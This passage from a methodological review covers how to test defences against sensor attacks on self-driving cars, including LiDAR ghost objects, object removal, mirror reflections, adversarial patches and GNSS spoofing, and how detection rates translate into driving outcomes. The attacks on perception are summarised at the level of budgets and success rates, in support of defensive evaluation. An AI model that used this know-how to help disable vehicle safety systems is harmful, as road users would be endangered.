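Testers should run every defence on the same attack and benign samples. Defences that need bounding boxes should get them from the same object detector. Before running a reimplemented defence on new data, testers should check that it reproduces its published result on the original data. Otherwise, they can't tell whether a poor result comes from the method or from a mistake in the reimplementation.

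Testers should also compare the defences' TPRs at the same FPR. On dense ghost cars, 3D-TC2 with PointPillars has a TPR of 98.6% at an FPR of 20.7%, and ADoPT has a TPR of 97.2% at an FPR of 4.5%. These results don't show which defence has the higher TPR at the same FPR. A tester could lower 3D-TC2's FPR to 4.5% by ignoring 78% of its alarms at random, so it can reach a TPR of at least 21% at that FPR. A better way of making it stricter would probably give a much higher TPR.

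To match false positive rates, testers should set each defence's threshold on separate benign data so that every defence stays below the same limit, then measure the TPRs on the shared attacks. The published 3D-TC2 has no adjustable threshold, but testers could add one by varying how many map cells inside a box must disagree with the box's class. If one defence flags objects and another flags frames, testers can match false alarms per hour of driving instead.

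Researchers should tune every defence on the same data and try a similar number of settings for each. If they adapt their own defence to a new sensor, they should adapt the others too. They could also ask each defence's original developers to choose its settings, or let another team run the comparison.

Small differences need confidence intervals. If both rates cover all 355 frames, ADoPT's TPR of 85.4% on sparse ghosts corresponds to 303 frames, and 3D-TC2's 84.2% with SECOND corresponds to 299. If the frames are also independent, the 95% confidence intervals are 81% to 89% for ADoPT and 80% to 88% for 3D-TC2.

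Because both defences judged the same frames, testers should count the frames on which they disagree. If they disagreed on only four, all in ADoPT's favour, a difference at least this lopsided in either direction would occur by chance 12.5% of the time. With more disagreements, the same four-frame lead would be weaker evidence. If they disagreed on 40 frames in every 355, testers would need about 3,400 independent attacked frames for a lead of four frames per 355 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

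## Attackers who know the defence

A true positive rate (TPR) measured on a fixed set of attacks is an average across attack types, weighted by how many attacks of each type the tester included. Suppose a test contains 100 attacks of type X, 100 of type Y and 10 of type Z, and the defence flags 99, 95 and 4 of them, respectively. Its TPR is 198/210, or 94%. An attacker who knows the defence could choose to use only type Z, and the defence would then catch 40% of the attacks.

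An attacker who knows the defence will choose the attack with the highest ASR after the defence, which is the ASR without the defence multiplied by the share of successful attacks that the defence misses. This isn't always the attack with the lowest TPR, because the attack also has to fool the object detector.

If type Z fools the object detector in 5% of attempts and type Y in 80%, type Y is better for the attacker because it succeeds in 80% × 5% = 4% of attempts, compared with 3% for type Z.

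In an adaptive test, testers look for this worst case by designing attacks against the particular defence. They may miss a better attack, so a low success rate means little unless they searched hard. The test report should therefore state:

- **Knowledge:** whether the attacker knows the object detector, the defence and its threshold.
- **Budget:** what the attacker can change, such as the number of false returns or the size of a patch.
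- **Goal:** what counts as success, for example a ghost object that the defence accepts or a real object that it rejects.
- **Search effort:** how many attacks or optimisation steps the testers tried, and whether the success rate was still rising when they stopped.

The table compares three published tests on these points. One is from *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023), which tested the camera defence PercepGuard with and without adaptive attackers.

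| | Shadow-Catcher | CARLO and the search for unexplained shadows | PercepGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The defence, including its decision boundary | The sensor and driving software, not the defence | The object detector and the defence |
| Budget | Up to 200 false returns in a shadow | Every return in a chosen sector | A patch of 20 to 60 pixels a side |
| Goal | Make the defence reject a real object | Hide a real object | Make a car pass as a person without an alarm |
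| Search effort | Calculation of the best possible result | Sector widened by 1° at a time | Up to 1,000 optimisation steps |

### Shadow-Catcher and the limit of 200 returns

An attacker could make Shadow-Catcher flag a real car by adding false returns to the car's shadow. Hau and colleagues call this an invalidation attack. They defend against it with the follow-up model, which sorts flagged objects into ghosts and real objects with disturbed shadows.

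The model uses two features, the number of clusters of returns in the shadow and the average number of returns per cluster. To make it reject a real object, the attacker has to imitate the clusters in a ghost's shadow. If the shadow already contains n₀ returns and the attacker adds n, the researchers assume that

number of clusters × average returns per cluster = n₀ + n.

They calculated which combinations an attacker could reach with 20, 40, 60, 100 and 200 returns. The model classified all of them as real objects under attack, so the researchers conclude that it is robust up to 200 returns. They assumed that the attacker could place every return perfectly. For the shadows it covers, this calculation is stronger evidence than a test on sample attacks, which might not include the attacker's best placement.

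However, the limit applies only to the follow-up model. Hau and colleagues acknowledge that one well-placed return can push the shadow score over its threshold. An attacker can therefore use a single return to make the version that relies on the score alone flag a real object. The published TPR and FPR are for that version, not the one that withstands 200 returns.

The calculation also assumes that the shadow contains no clusters before the attack. This was true of 1,899 of the 2,202 real shadows (86%), but 182 already had at least five and would probably need fewer added returns. An attacker who can choose the target would look for one of these, so the worst case is probably among the 14% of shadows that the calculation leaves out.

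The budget is out of date too, since Zhang and colleagues cite later demonstrations with 4,200 and 16,000 false returns.

Their main test of ghost detection did not use adaptive attacks. They assume an attacker with full knowledge of the defence, but they made the ghosts by thinning out recorded objects and did not adjust them to lower the shadow score. The published TPR of 94% therefore applies only to attackers who do not adapt to the defence. Testers should measure both ghost detection and resistance to invalidation attacks on the complete system, because a follow-up model that classified every flagged object as real would resist all invalidation attacks but never reject a ghost.

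### Objects erased from the point cloud

*You Can't See Me* tests two existing defences against its Physical Removal Attack, which makes driving software discard the returns from a real object. The researchers simulated the attack on 100 pedestrians and 100 vehicles in KITTI scenes, 6 to 28 metres from the sensor. They chose objects that Baidu Apollo's object detector normally finds with high confidence, which made the attacker's task harder.

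When the attack erased an object completely, it succeeded every time against PointPillars with CARLO, as expected, because CARLO inspects boxes and an erased object has none. When the attack erased only part of an object, it had to erase less with CARLO than without it. The sector needed to hide a pedestrian fell from 3.34° to 2.7° on average, and the sector needed to hide a vehicle fell from 8.77° to 7.98°.

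CARLO made it easier to hide objects. PointPillars sometimes still detected an object from its few remaining returns, but CARLO then misclassified the sparse object as a ghost and deleted it. The size of this effect probably depends on CARLO's threshold, which the researchers set to zero.

They also rebuilt Hau and Demetriou's defence, which searches for shadows that have no reported object in front of them. They discarded 120 of the 200 targets because these did not match the defence's region of interest. The defence detected none of the other 80, a TPR of 0%, and raised no false alarms.

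Hau and Demetriou had measured a TPR of 98.4% on the same dataset, but their simulated attack left the object's returns in the point cloud. The defence needs these returns to confirm that a shadow belongs to a hidden object, and the Physical Removal Attack deletes them. A test with equal numbers of both attacks would have given a TPR of about 49%, which is far from the result for either attack alone.

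The attacker didn't need to know the defence to get these results. An attacker who knew it could do at least as well, because the same attack would still be available.

The paper proposes two new defences. One, Fake Shadow Detection, compares the shadows in the point cloud with those that the detected objects should cast. It raises an alarm if more than about 15 cubic metres of shadow remain unexplained. It flagged 91.2% of the 80 attack samples and 17.5% of 80 benign ones. At ten frames a second, this false positive rate would mean almost two false alarms a second.

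Azimuth-based Detection looks for a horizontal gap of more than 1° in the LiDAR returns. It flagged all 3,000 simulated attack scenes and about 0.02% of 7,480 benign KITTI scenes (one or two scenes). It also made no mistakes on 611 attacked and 75 benign scenes recorded with a Velodyne VLP-16. At ten frames a second, a false-positive rate of 0.02% would still produce about seven false alarms an hour. Wet roads might cause more, because they return few echoes.

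The defence looks for empty gaps wider than 1°. Its TPR of 100% comes from simulated attacks that closely match this rule, erasing sectors 1° to 22° wide. The researchers say the method can't be extended to ghost objects or to attacks that hide an object by adding false returns around it. They did not test either new defence against an attacker who knew about it.

### PercepGuard with and without adaptive attackers

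PercepGuard addresses misclassification, in which the object detector finds a real object but reports the wrong class. For example, an attacker could mount a screen on the back of a car so that the self-driving car behind identifies the front car as a person and brakes.

A tracker links an object's bounding boxes from frame to frame. PercepGuard feeds their positions, heights and widths into a neural network, which predicts the object's class without using the image. If the prediction differs from the class the object detector assigned, PercepGuard raises an alarm. It needs about five frames to make a reliable prediction.

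Man and colleagues added simulated patches to cars in BDD100K, a public set of driving videos from the United States. Some attackers tried only to make the object detector report a person. Adaptive attackers also tried to change the detector's boxes so that PercepGuard would predict a person. In the table, ASR is the share of cars that the object detector misclassified without PercepGuard raising an alarm.

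| Patch size in pixels | TPR, attacker unaware of the defence | ASR, attacker unaware of the defence | TPR, adaptive attacker | ASR, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 | 99.6% | 0.3% | 98.7% | 0.9% |
| 40 × 40 | 100% | 0% | 90.3% | 7.8% |
| 60 × 60 | 100% | 0% | 85.7% | 12.6% |

The false positive rate was 5% in every case, because neither kind of attacker changes the benign samples. With adaptive attackers, the share of missed attacks rose from 1.3% to 14.3% as the patches grew. In a test without adaptive attackers, larger patches would have seemed no more dangerous than small ones.

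The largest patch would cover the back of most cars in the recordings, and the researchers estimate that a big enough outdoor display could cost $40,000. They also simulated a projector powerful enough to alter more than half of the image, which reduced the TPR to 42%. The paper lists an ASR of 62.7% for this attack, but its formula gives 88.1% × (1 − 42.35%) = 51%.

To make PercepGuard harder to evade, Man and colleagues added the car's own velocity and its velocity relative to the object. They tested this version on simulated drives with the largest patch. The TPR was 99.4% against adaptive attackers who controlled only the camera, 85.3% against those who also controlled the speed sensor, and 72.7% against those who controlled the LiDAR as well. The FPR was about 8%.

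The researchers credit the velocity data with raising the TPR from 85.7% to 99.4%. But the lower figure comes from real recordings and the higher one from simulation, so some of the improvement may be due to the change of dataset. The abstract also gives an FPR of 5% and a TPR of 99% against adaptive attacks. The 5% comes from recordings on which the TPR reached 99% only for the smallest patch.

In road tests with a screen and a projector, PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks, including all the adaptive ones. The adaptive attacks fooled the object detector in 45.5% of attempts with the screen and 20% with the projector, which could mean as few as six successful attacks (5 of 11 and 1 of 5). If there were only six, the lower 95% confidence limit on the TPR for adaptive attacks would be 61%.

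PercepGuard did much worse against a kind of attack it was not built to detect. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes an attack that shifts an object's boxes slightly instead of changing its class. PercepGuard flagged 4 of 400 attack scenes, or 1%. Since it flags about 5% of benign tracks, even those four alarms may have been unrelated to the attack.

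### False alarms as the attacker's goal

Man and colleagues' adaptive attackers tried to avoid an alarm, but other attackers may want to cause one. If a defence deletes flagged objects, an attacker can hide a pedestrian by making the defence flag them. If the car brakes whenever the defence flags a frame, an attacker can stop the car without creating a ghost.

The FPR on benign data does not limit how often an attacker can cause false alarms. It is measured only on samples without an attack, so it excludes real cars whose shadows an attacker has disturbed. Azimuth-based Detection has an FPR of 0.02%, but an attacker who can erase returns could set off its alarm in almost every frame.

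If an attacker tricks a defence into rejecting a real pedestrian, a test that counts frames will even record a true positive.

Testers should therefore also report the share of real objects that an attacker causes the defence to reject. This could be called the induced rejection rate. The denominator should include only objects that the object detector finds and the defence accepts when there is no attack.

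For example, suppose the object detector finds 1,000 real objects and the defence wrongly flags 50 of them without an attack. The FPR is 5%. An attacker then targets the other 950, and the defence rejects 380. The induced rejection rate is 380 / 950 = 40%. If the original 50 mistakes also remain, the defence rejects 430 of the 1,000 objects, or 43%. In general, with F as the FPR and R as the induced rejection rate, the total share is

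F + (1 − F) × R.

Testers should separately count objects the object detector itself loses under attack, because the attacker would have hidden those even without the defence. They should also let an attacker with the same budget try to hide the same objects with the defence switched off. If the attacker can hide 10% of objects without the defence and 45% with it, the defence has made hiding easier, as CARLO did in the removal tests.

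The induced rejection rate depends on the attacker's budget, so testers should report it for several budgets, such as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 added returns. The results would then still be useful when attackers get better equipment. Reporting the rate separately for each object class and distance would show whether pedestrians close to the car are easier to remove than distant vehicles.

Some published studies have already measured something close to this rate. Hallyburton and colleagues measured how often added returns made CARLO reject distant real cars, and Bouferroum and colleagues measured the share of returns that MirrorGuard removed from real objects beside a ghost.

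Developers can also reduce what an attacker gains from a false alarm. Man and colleagues recommend that PercepGuard send the planner an anomaly warning instead of an instruction to ignore the object, so that a false alarm would not remove a real pedestrian from the planner's list of objects.

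## From detection rates to driving outcomes

A detection rate measures how often a defence is right, but not what the car then does. The defence's output passes through a tracker, a prediction module and a planner before it affects the brakes, and each of these can cancel an error or make it worse.

### From a flag to the brakes

Suppose the object detector reports a ghost car 20 metres ahead. The tracker treats the ghost as an object only after its bounding box has appeared in several frames. The ghost's predicted path can make the planner brake only after that.

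Defences intervene at different points in this chain. MirrorGuard deletes returns before the object detector runs, CARLO deletes boxes before they reach the tracker, and PercepGuard's developers recommend warning the planner. Timing matters most for a defence that deletes boxes, because once the tracker has accepted a ghost, deleting its next box only makes the tracker estimate the ghost's new position.

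Later modules can absorb an error. According to the 2025 review of sensor attacks by Zhang and colleagues, Baidu Apollo smooths an object's path before predicting its movement, and may skip the prediction if the object is barely moving. An attack that makes a parked car seem to shift slightly may therefore never affect the planner.

The modules after perception can also amplify a perception error. LiDAR attackers have trouble placing a convincing ghost (a false object) within 5 metres of a modern sensor, but a moving ghost at medium range can have the same effect as a close one if the prediction module forecasts that it will cut in front of the car. The planner then brakes hard even though no real or false object is close.

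### Requiring several flags

Developers can reduce false alarms by requiring at least k flags in the last n frames. If each frame has an independent probability p of a flag, the probability of an alarm in a given window of n frames is

P(alarm) = Σ (from j = k to n) C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j).

The table applies this to a hypothetical defence that flags 80% of attacked frames and 5% of benign ones, running at ten frames a second. The last column gives the earliest possible alarm, counted from the first attacked frame.

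| Rule | Attacked windows with an alarm | Benign windows with an alarm | Benign windows with an alarm, per hour | Earliest alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 80% | 5% | 1,800 | 0 s |
| 3 of 5 | 94.2% | 0.12% | 42 | 0.2 s |
| 5 of 10 | 99.4% | 0.0064% | 2.3 | 0.4 s |
| 5 of 5 | 32.8% | 0.00003% | 0.01 | 0.4 s |

The 5-of-10 rule catches more attacks than a single frame does and cuts alarms on benign data by a factor of almost 800. But it adds an average delay of about half a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres.

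These figures no longer hold if errors are correlated across frames. Suppose 1% of ordinary situations, such as a pedestrian in front of a lorry, trigger a flag in every frame. No rule of this kind can then bring the false positive rate below 1%, which is more than 150 times the 0.0064% in the table. The gain in detection can also disappear. If the defence misses one ghost in five because of the ghost's position, it will miss that ghost in all ten frames, and the TPR will stay at 80%.

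Testers should therefore run the complete rule on recorded sequences and count the alarms, instead of calculating them from a rate per frame.

### False alarms exchanged for delay

*High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection* (Sabir, Pang and Ashraf, 2026) illustrates this trade-off on recorded data. It presents a detector for forged satellite signals that slowly pull a car's estimated position away from the true one. Because the study concerns localisation, its rates don't carry over to defences against ghost objects. The detector compares the movement implied by the satellite position estimates with the movement measured by the car's other sensors. It raises an alarm only after a set number of consecutive samples have each had an estimated attack probability of at least 60%.

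| Consecutive flags required | False positive rate per sample | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75% | 1.0 s |
| 8 | 0.27% | 3.5 s |
| 11 | 0.13% | 5.5 s |

Going from 3 flags to 11 cut the false positive rate to about a sixth and added 4.5 seconds. The benefit would have been much larger if the errors were independent. If each flag has a probability of about 20%, three independent flags in a row have a probability of 0.75%, and eight in a row 0.0002%. The measured rate was more than a thousand times higher, so the false flags must have come in long runs. In another recording, 29 false alarm samples belonged to two episodes.

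The researchers chose the rule of eight flags on separate validation data and applied it unchanged to other recordings. In one set, it flagged 95% of the spoofed samples but never raised an alarm for one of the four attacks. Alarms for the other three came after an average delay of 19 seconds. In a single continuous drive, the delay averaged 35 seconds and the false positive rate was 12.7%.

A related detector by the same team, described in *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026), had a similar problem. Its false alarm rate rose from 0.9% to 12.6% at a new location, although it still caught nearly every spoofed sample. A rule tuned to give an acceptable delay and false alarm rate on one route may not give either on another.

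A delay of several seconds may be tolerable while a position drifts slowly. It is useless against a ghost car 8 metres ahead.

### Can the tracker make up for deleted objects?

Xiao and colleagues, who developed LOP, argue that a defence does limited harm when it mistakenly deletes real objects, because trackers tolerate gaps in detection. They say a tracker creates a track after 6 frames and drops it only after the object has been missing for 60.

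The argument works for an object the tracker already follows, provided the deletions are random. A defence that deletes each real box with an independent probability of 6.9% will practically never delete the same object's box in 60 consecutive frames. But a real car parked in front of a lorry can trigger the same wrong deletion repeatedly as the self-driving car approaches. At ten frames a second, 60 frames last 6 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h covers 83 metres. The tracker could therefore lose the parked car before the self-driving car reaches it.

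New objects, such as a child stepping out from behind a van, get much less protection because they have no track yet. Suppose the tracker needs six consecutive frames to create a track and restarts its count after every gap. With random deletions at 6.9%, creating a track takes 7.8 frames on average instead of 6, which adds only 0.2 seconds. With the 27% deletion rate estimated earlier for a crude camera check, it takes 20.8 frames, which adds 1.5 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels about 20 metres in that time.

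A tracker that tolerates gaps also keeps ghosts for longer. Once a ghost has a track, the tracker may keep it for another 6 seconds even if the defence deletes every further box. If a defence deletes a random half of a ghost's boxes, 19% of 30-frame attacks would still produce the six detections in a row needed for a track. A defence that acts on boxes should therefore be able to cancel the track as well.

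The figures of 6 and 60 aren't universal either. Zhang and colleagues ran the AB3DMOT tracker on nuScenes data and changed a nearby car's class to motorcycle. After half a second, the tracker discarded the car's track and its history. The new motorcycle track was too short for the prediction module, so the car had no predicted path. The experiment changed an object's class instead of deleting the object, but it shows how quickly some trackers discard an object's history.

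There is good evidence that trackers can defeat attacks. *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested three published attacks that hide stop signs from a camera, in simulated drives at 16 to 48 km/h in varied light and weather. Frame by frame, the attacks worked about as well as their developers had reported. One hid the sign in more than 90% of frames taken within 10 metres of it.

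Even so, two of the three attacks never made the car run the stop sign, and the third did so only at 16 km/h. The tracker had started tracking the sign from further away, and the track was still active when the car had to stop. At 16 km/h, the lowest speed, the car spent so long near the sign that the track expired. A tracker that keeps a track for a fixed number of frames without a detection therefore protects a slow car over a shorter distance than a fast one.

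An attack that fools the object detector in almost every frame may be harmless, so a defence that stops it may not prevent any accidents.

### How rarely researchers tested whole vehicles

By 2022, few researchers had tested how their attacks or defences affected a car's driving. Shen and colleagues reviewed 53 papers and found that 16 of the 63 attack and defence evaluations in them (25.4%) included a vehicle-level test. For attacks on camera-based object detection, the share was 7.4%. In a comparable review of drone research, every attack study had tested the complete system.

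Cost explains part of the gap. Shen and colleagues cite a price of about $250,000 for a suitable research vehicle, and crash tests are dangerous. They recommend simulation as the main method, with physical tests as a check. They compared stop sign detection in 20 physical drives with a matching simulation and found an average correlation of 0.75. This supports using simulation for the stop sign attack, but a camera's view of a printed sign is easier to simulate than a laser or mirror interfering with LiDAR.

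In a 2025 review, Zhang and colleagues found that researchers had evaluated only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation against a system that combines several sensors. An object that vanishes from the LiDAR data may still be visible to the camera, so many published attacks might fail on a car that uses both. Zhang and colleagues also warn against treating a few connected AI models as a complete driving system, because details such as Apollo's smoothing can determine whether an error affects braking.

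### MirrorGuard from returns to collisions

MirrorGuard, published in November 2026, is unusual because its developers followed the same type of attack from single LiDAR returns to collisions. Bouferroum and colleagues first limit their claim to attacks that use one flat, stationary mirror at the roadside. The mirror must be large enough for the LiDAR to register as a flat surface and bright compared with its surroundings. The ghost object it creates must lie within a limited depth behind the mirror and stay in view over consecutive scans. They make no claim about hidden objects, curved or moving mirrors, or the effects of weather.

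The nine real recordings combine three mirror angles with three mirror sizes, from 0.18 to 0.60 square metres. The researchers labelled returns by hand and scored 224 scans containing 21,837 returns from the ghost vehicle. Pooled recall was 96.31%, with a range of 93.5% to 100% across the recordings, and pooled precision was 98.30%, with a range of 94.2% to 100%, so the defence did not fail completely on any recording. Wrong removals were rare, but more likely behind a suspected mirror than elsewhere.

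#### A delay that the scan count hides

MirrorGuard normally needs four observations to confirm a ghost, but it holds back returns from suspicious directions for about half a second and cleans the old scans before releasing them. As a result, in four recordings it removed returns from the first scan in which the ghost was labelled, and in the other five it started one scan later.

In the closed-loop tests, held returns reached the driving software 0.73 seconds after their scan, compared with 0.13 seconds for the rest. In the real recordings, about 5% of each scan was in the held region. The software would therefore receive data on most real objects on time, but data on a pedestrian in a suspicious direction would arrive 0.6 seconds late. Counting the delay in scans leaves out its effect on driving. At 30 km/h the car travels 5 metres in 0.6 seconds, more than the 4.3 metres it needs to stop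 under hard braking.

Releasing the returns after one scan instead would lower recall only from 96.31% to 94.92%. Whether the longer hold is worthwhile depends on how often real objects appear in the held region and how much harm the remaining ghost returns do.

#### The effect on the driving software

The object detectors rarely reported the mirror's ghost as a car. In 216 recorded scans with a ghost, CenterPoint did so 13 times and PointPillars 4 times. With MirrorGuard, neither did. Judged by these detections alone, the attack would have a success rate of at most 6% and hardly seem worth defending against.

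But Autoware also brakes for obstacles it can't classify. In the three recordings with the largest mirror, simple clustering of returns put a ghost obstacle in the car's path in 41 of 85 scans without MirrorGuard and in 1 of 85 with it. CenterPoint found 3,296 real objects without MirrorGuard and still found 3,275 of them after MirrorGuard's cleaning, a loss of 0.6%.

#### Driving with and without the defence

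In the closed-loop test, Autoware drove a simulated car through a right turn past a mirror that reflected the car itself and was set at 45° or 60°. Bouferroum and colleagues ran each condition ten times per angle, and did some further runs at 45° with another car following.

| Condition | Needless stops, 45° | Needless stops, 60° | Rear-end collisions, 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mirror, MirrorGuard on | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 5 |
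| Mirror board with reflection switched off | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 4 |
| Attack, no defence | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 5 |
| Attack, MirrorGuard on | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 5 |

The second row rules out the board itself as the cause of the stops. MirrorGuard removed 98.9% of the false returns at 45°, and the 22 to 40 that remained in each run were too few to create a track.

If the five runs in each of the last two rows were independent, chance alone would produce such a complete split in collisions less than 1% of the time. The collision rate with MirrorGuard is much less certain, because five runs without a collision are compatible with a true rate of up to 45%. The runs differed only in when parts of the driving software started, so they provide little evidence about other junctions, speeds or traffic. No one has repeated the closed-loop test with a real car.

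MirrorGuard needs several observations to confirm an attack, which becomes a weakness at higher speeds. On a straight simulated road at 35 km/h, it missed a ghost in one of five drives at each of two mirror angles, because the ghost appeared in only three scans. However, those ghosts were also nearly too brief for Autoware's tracker, which reported them at most once.

#### What the benign drives leave open

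In the 25 simulated drives without a mirror, MirrorGuard did not remove or hold back anything, so the planner received the same data as it would have without the defence. In the real city drives, MirrorGuard removed none of the 64,006 returns from objects on the road ahead. These returns average about 139 per scan and probably come from only one or two vehicles at a time, so the total represents few objects.

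Another limitation of the simulated drives is that the benign runs contained no real obstacle that required a stop, since no car stopped in any of them. A test of harm would put a pedestrian near a shop window or a suspected mirror and check whether MirrorGuard makes the car brake later. This test is particularly important because returns were held for 0.73 seconds.

#### An attacker who knows MirrorGuard

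MirrorGuard confirms a ghost partly by its darkness, since a mirror weakens the light twice. An attacker who knew this would want a brighter ghost, but that may be hard to arrange, because even a white car reflected in the mirror appeared at only 13.5% of the brightness of its surroundings. Bouferroum and colleagues therefore brightened the ghosts artificially. At about twice the recorded brightness, recall fell to 89.3% on the real recordings and 81.6% in simulation, but the simulated car still didn't stop in any of ten runs.

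For even brighter ghosts, the paper suggests switching off the darkness test. Recall on the real recordings then stays at 89.2% for ghosts up to 100 times the recorded brightness. In the closed-loop test, the car again didn't stop in any of ten runs at 3.6 times the recorded brightness. But developers have to choose a version before they know what attack the car will face, and without the darkness test, MirrorGuard catches 89.2% of the returns from ordinary ghosts instead of 96.3%.

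The researchers also made the mirror harder to find. Deleting three quarters of its returns reduced recall to 89.0%, while halving their brightness had almost no effect. In the test with real objects beside a ghost, a car lost at most 1.2% of its returns, less than a pedestrian did.

These tests are more thorough than most, but they vary one property at a time and don't search for the best combination. An informed attacker could also use the list of covered attacks to find untested ones. For example, MirrorGuard accepts ghosts up to 19 metres behind the mirror, and the simulated ghosts were at most 12.8 metres behind it. The claim doesn't cover a deeper ghost or one reflected by two mirrors. Such an attack might be harder to build or less likely to make a car brake, but only a closed-loop test could confirm that.

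### Outcomes to report

Testers should report collisions for the same attack with and without the defence, and separate those in which the car hits something from those in which another vehicle hits it. Any test of ghost objects should include a following car, since the main danger of a needless stop is being hit from behind.

Testers need to define precisely what counts as a needless stop. In the MirrorGuard experiment, the undefended car stood still for a median of 0.88 seconds and never for as long as 2 seconds. A tester who counted only stops of 2 seconds or more would have recorded no successful attacks, although the following car crashed every time. Hard braking without a full stop can cause the same crash, so testers should also record the strongest deceleration and the lowest speed.

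Testers should measure time to detection in seconds, from the first false or missing return until the defence changes what the planner receives. An average over detected attacks leaves out the missed ones, such as the attack in the satellite study that never triggered an alarm. Testers can avoid this by reporting the share of all attacks stopped before the car began to brake or, for attacks that hide objects, while the car could still stop in time.

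To measure the harm a defence does when there is no attack, testers should run the same scenes with the defence on and off. The scenes need real hazards, such as a pedestrian stepping out or a stationary car behind a bend, because a defence that deletes real objects or delays their detection does no visible harm on an empty road. The results should include extra collisions, extra needless stops and any delay in braking.

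The harm a defence causes in ordinary driving can outweigh a large benefit under attack. Suppose a defence prevents 90 of every 100 needless stops that attackers would cause, but causes one needless stop per 100 hours of ordinary driving. If a car meets one such attack in 10,000 hours, the defence prevents 0.9 stops and causes 100. To avoid increasing the total number of needless stops, it could cause no more than one in about 11,000 hours. The expected-cost rule for thresholds can weigh outcomes that differ in severity, for instance when the defence prevents rear-end collisions but delays braking for pedestrians.
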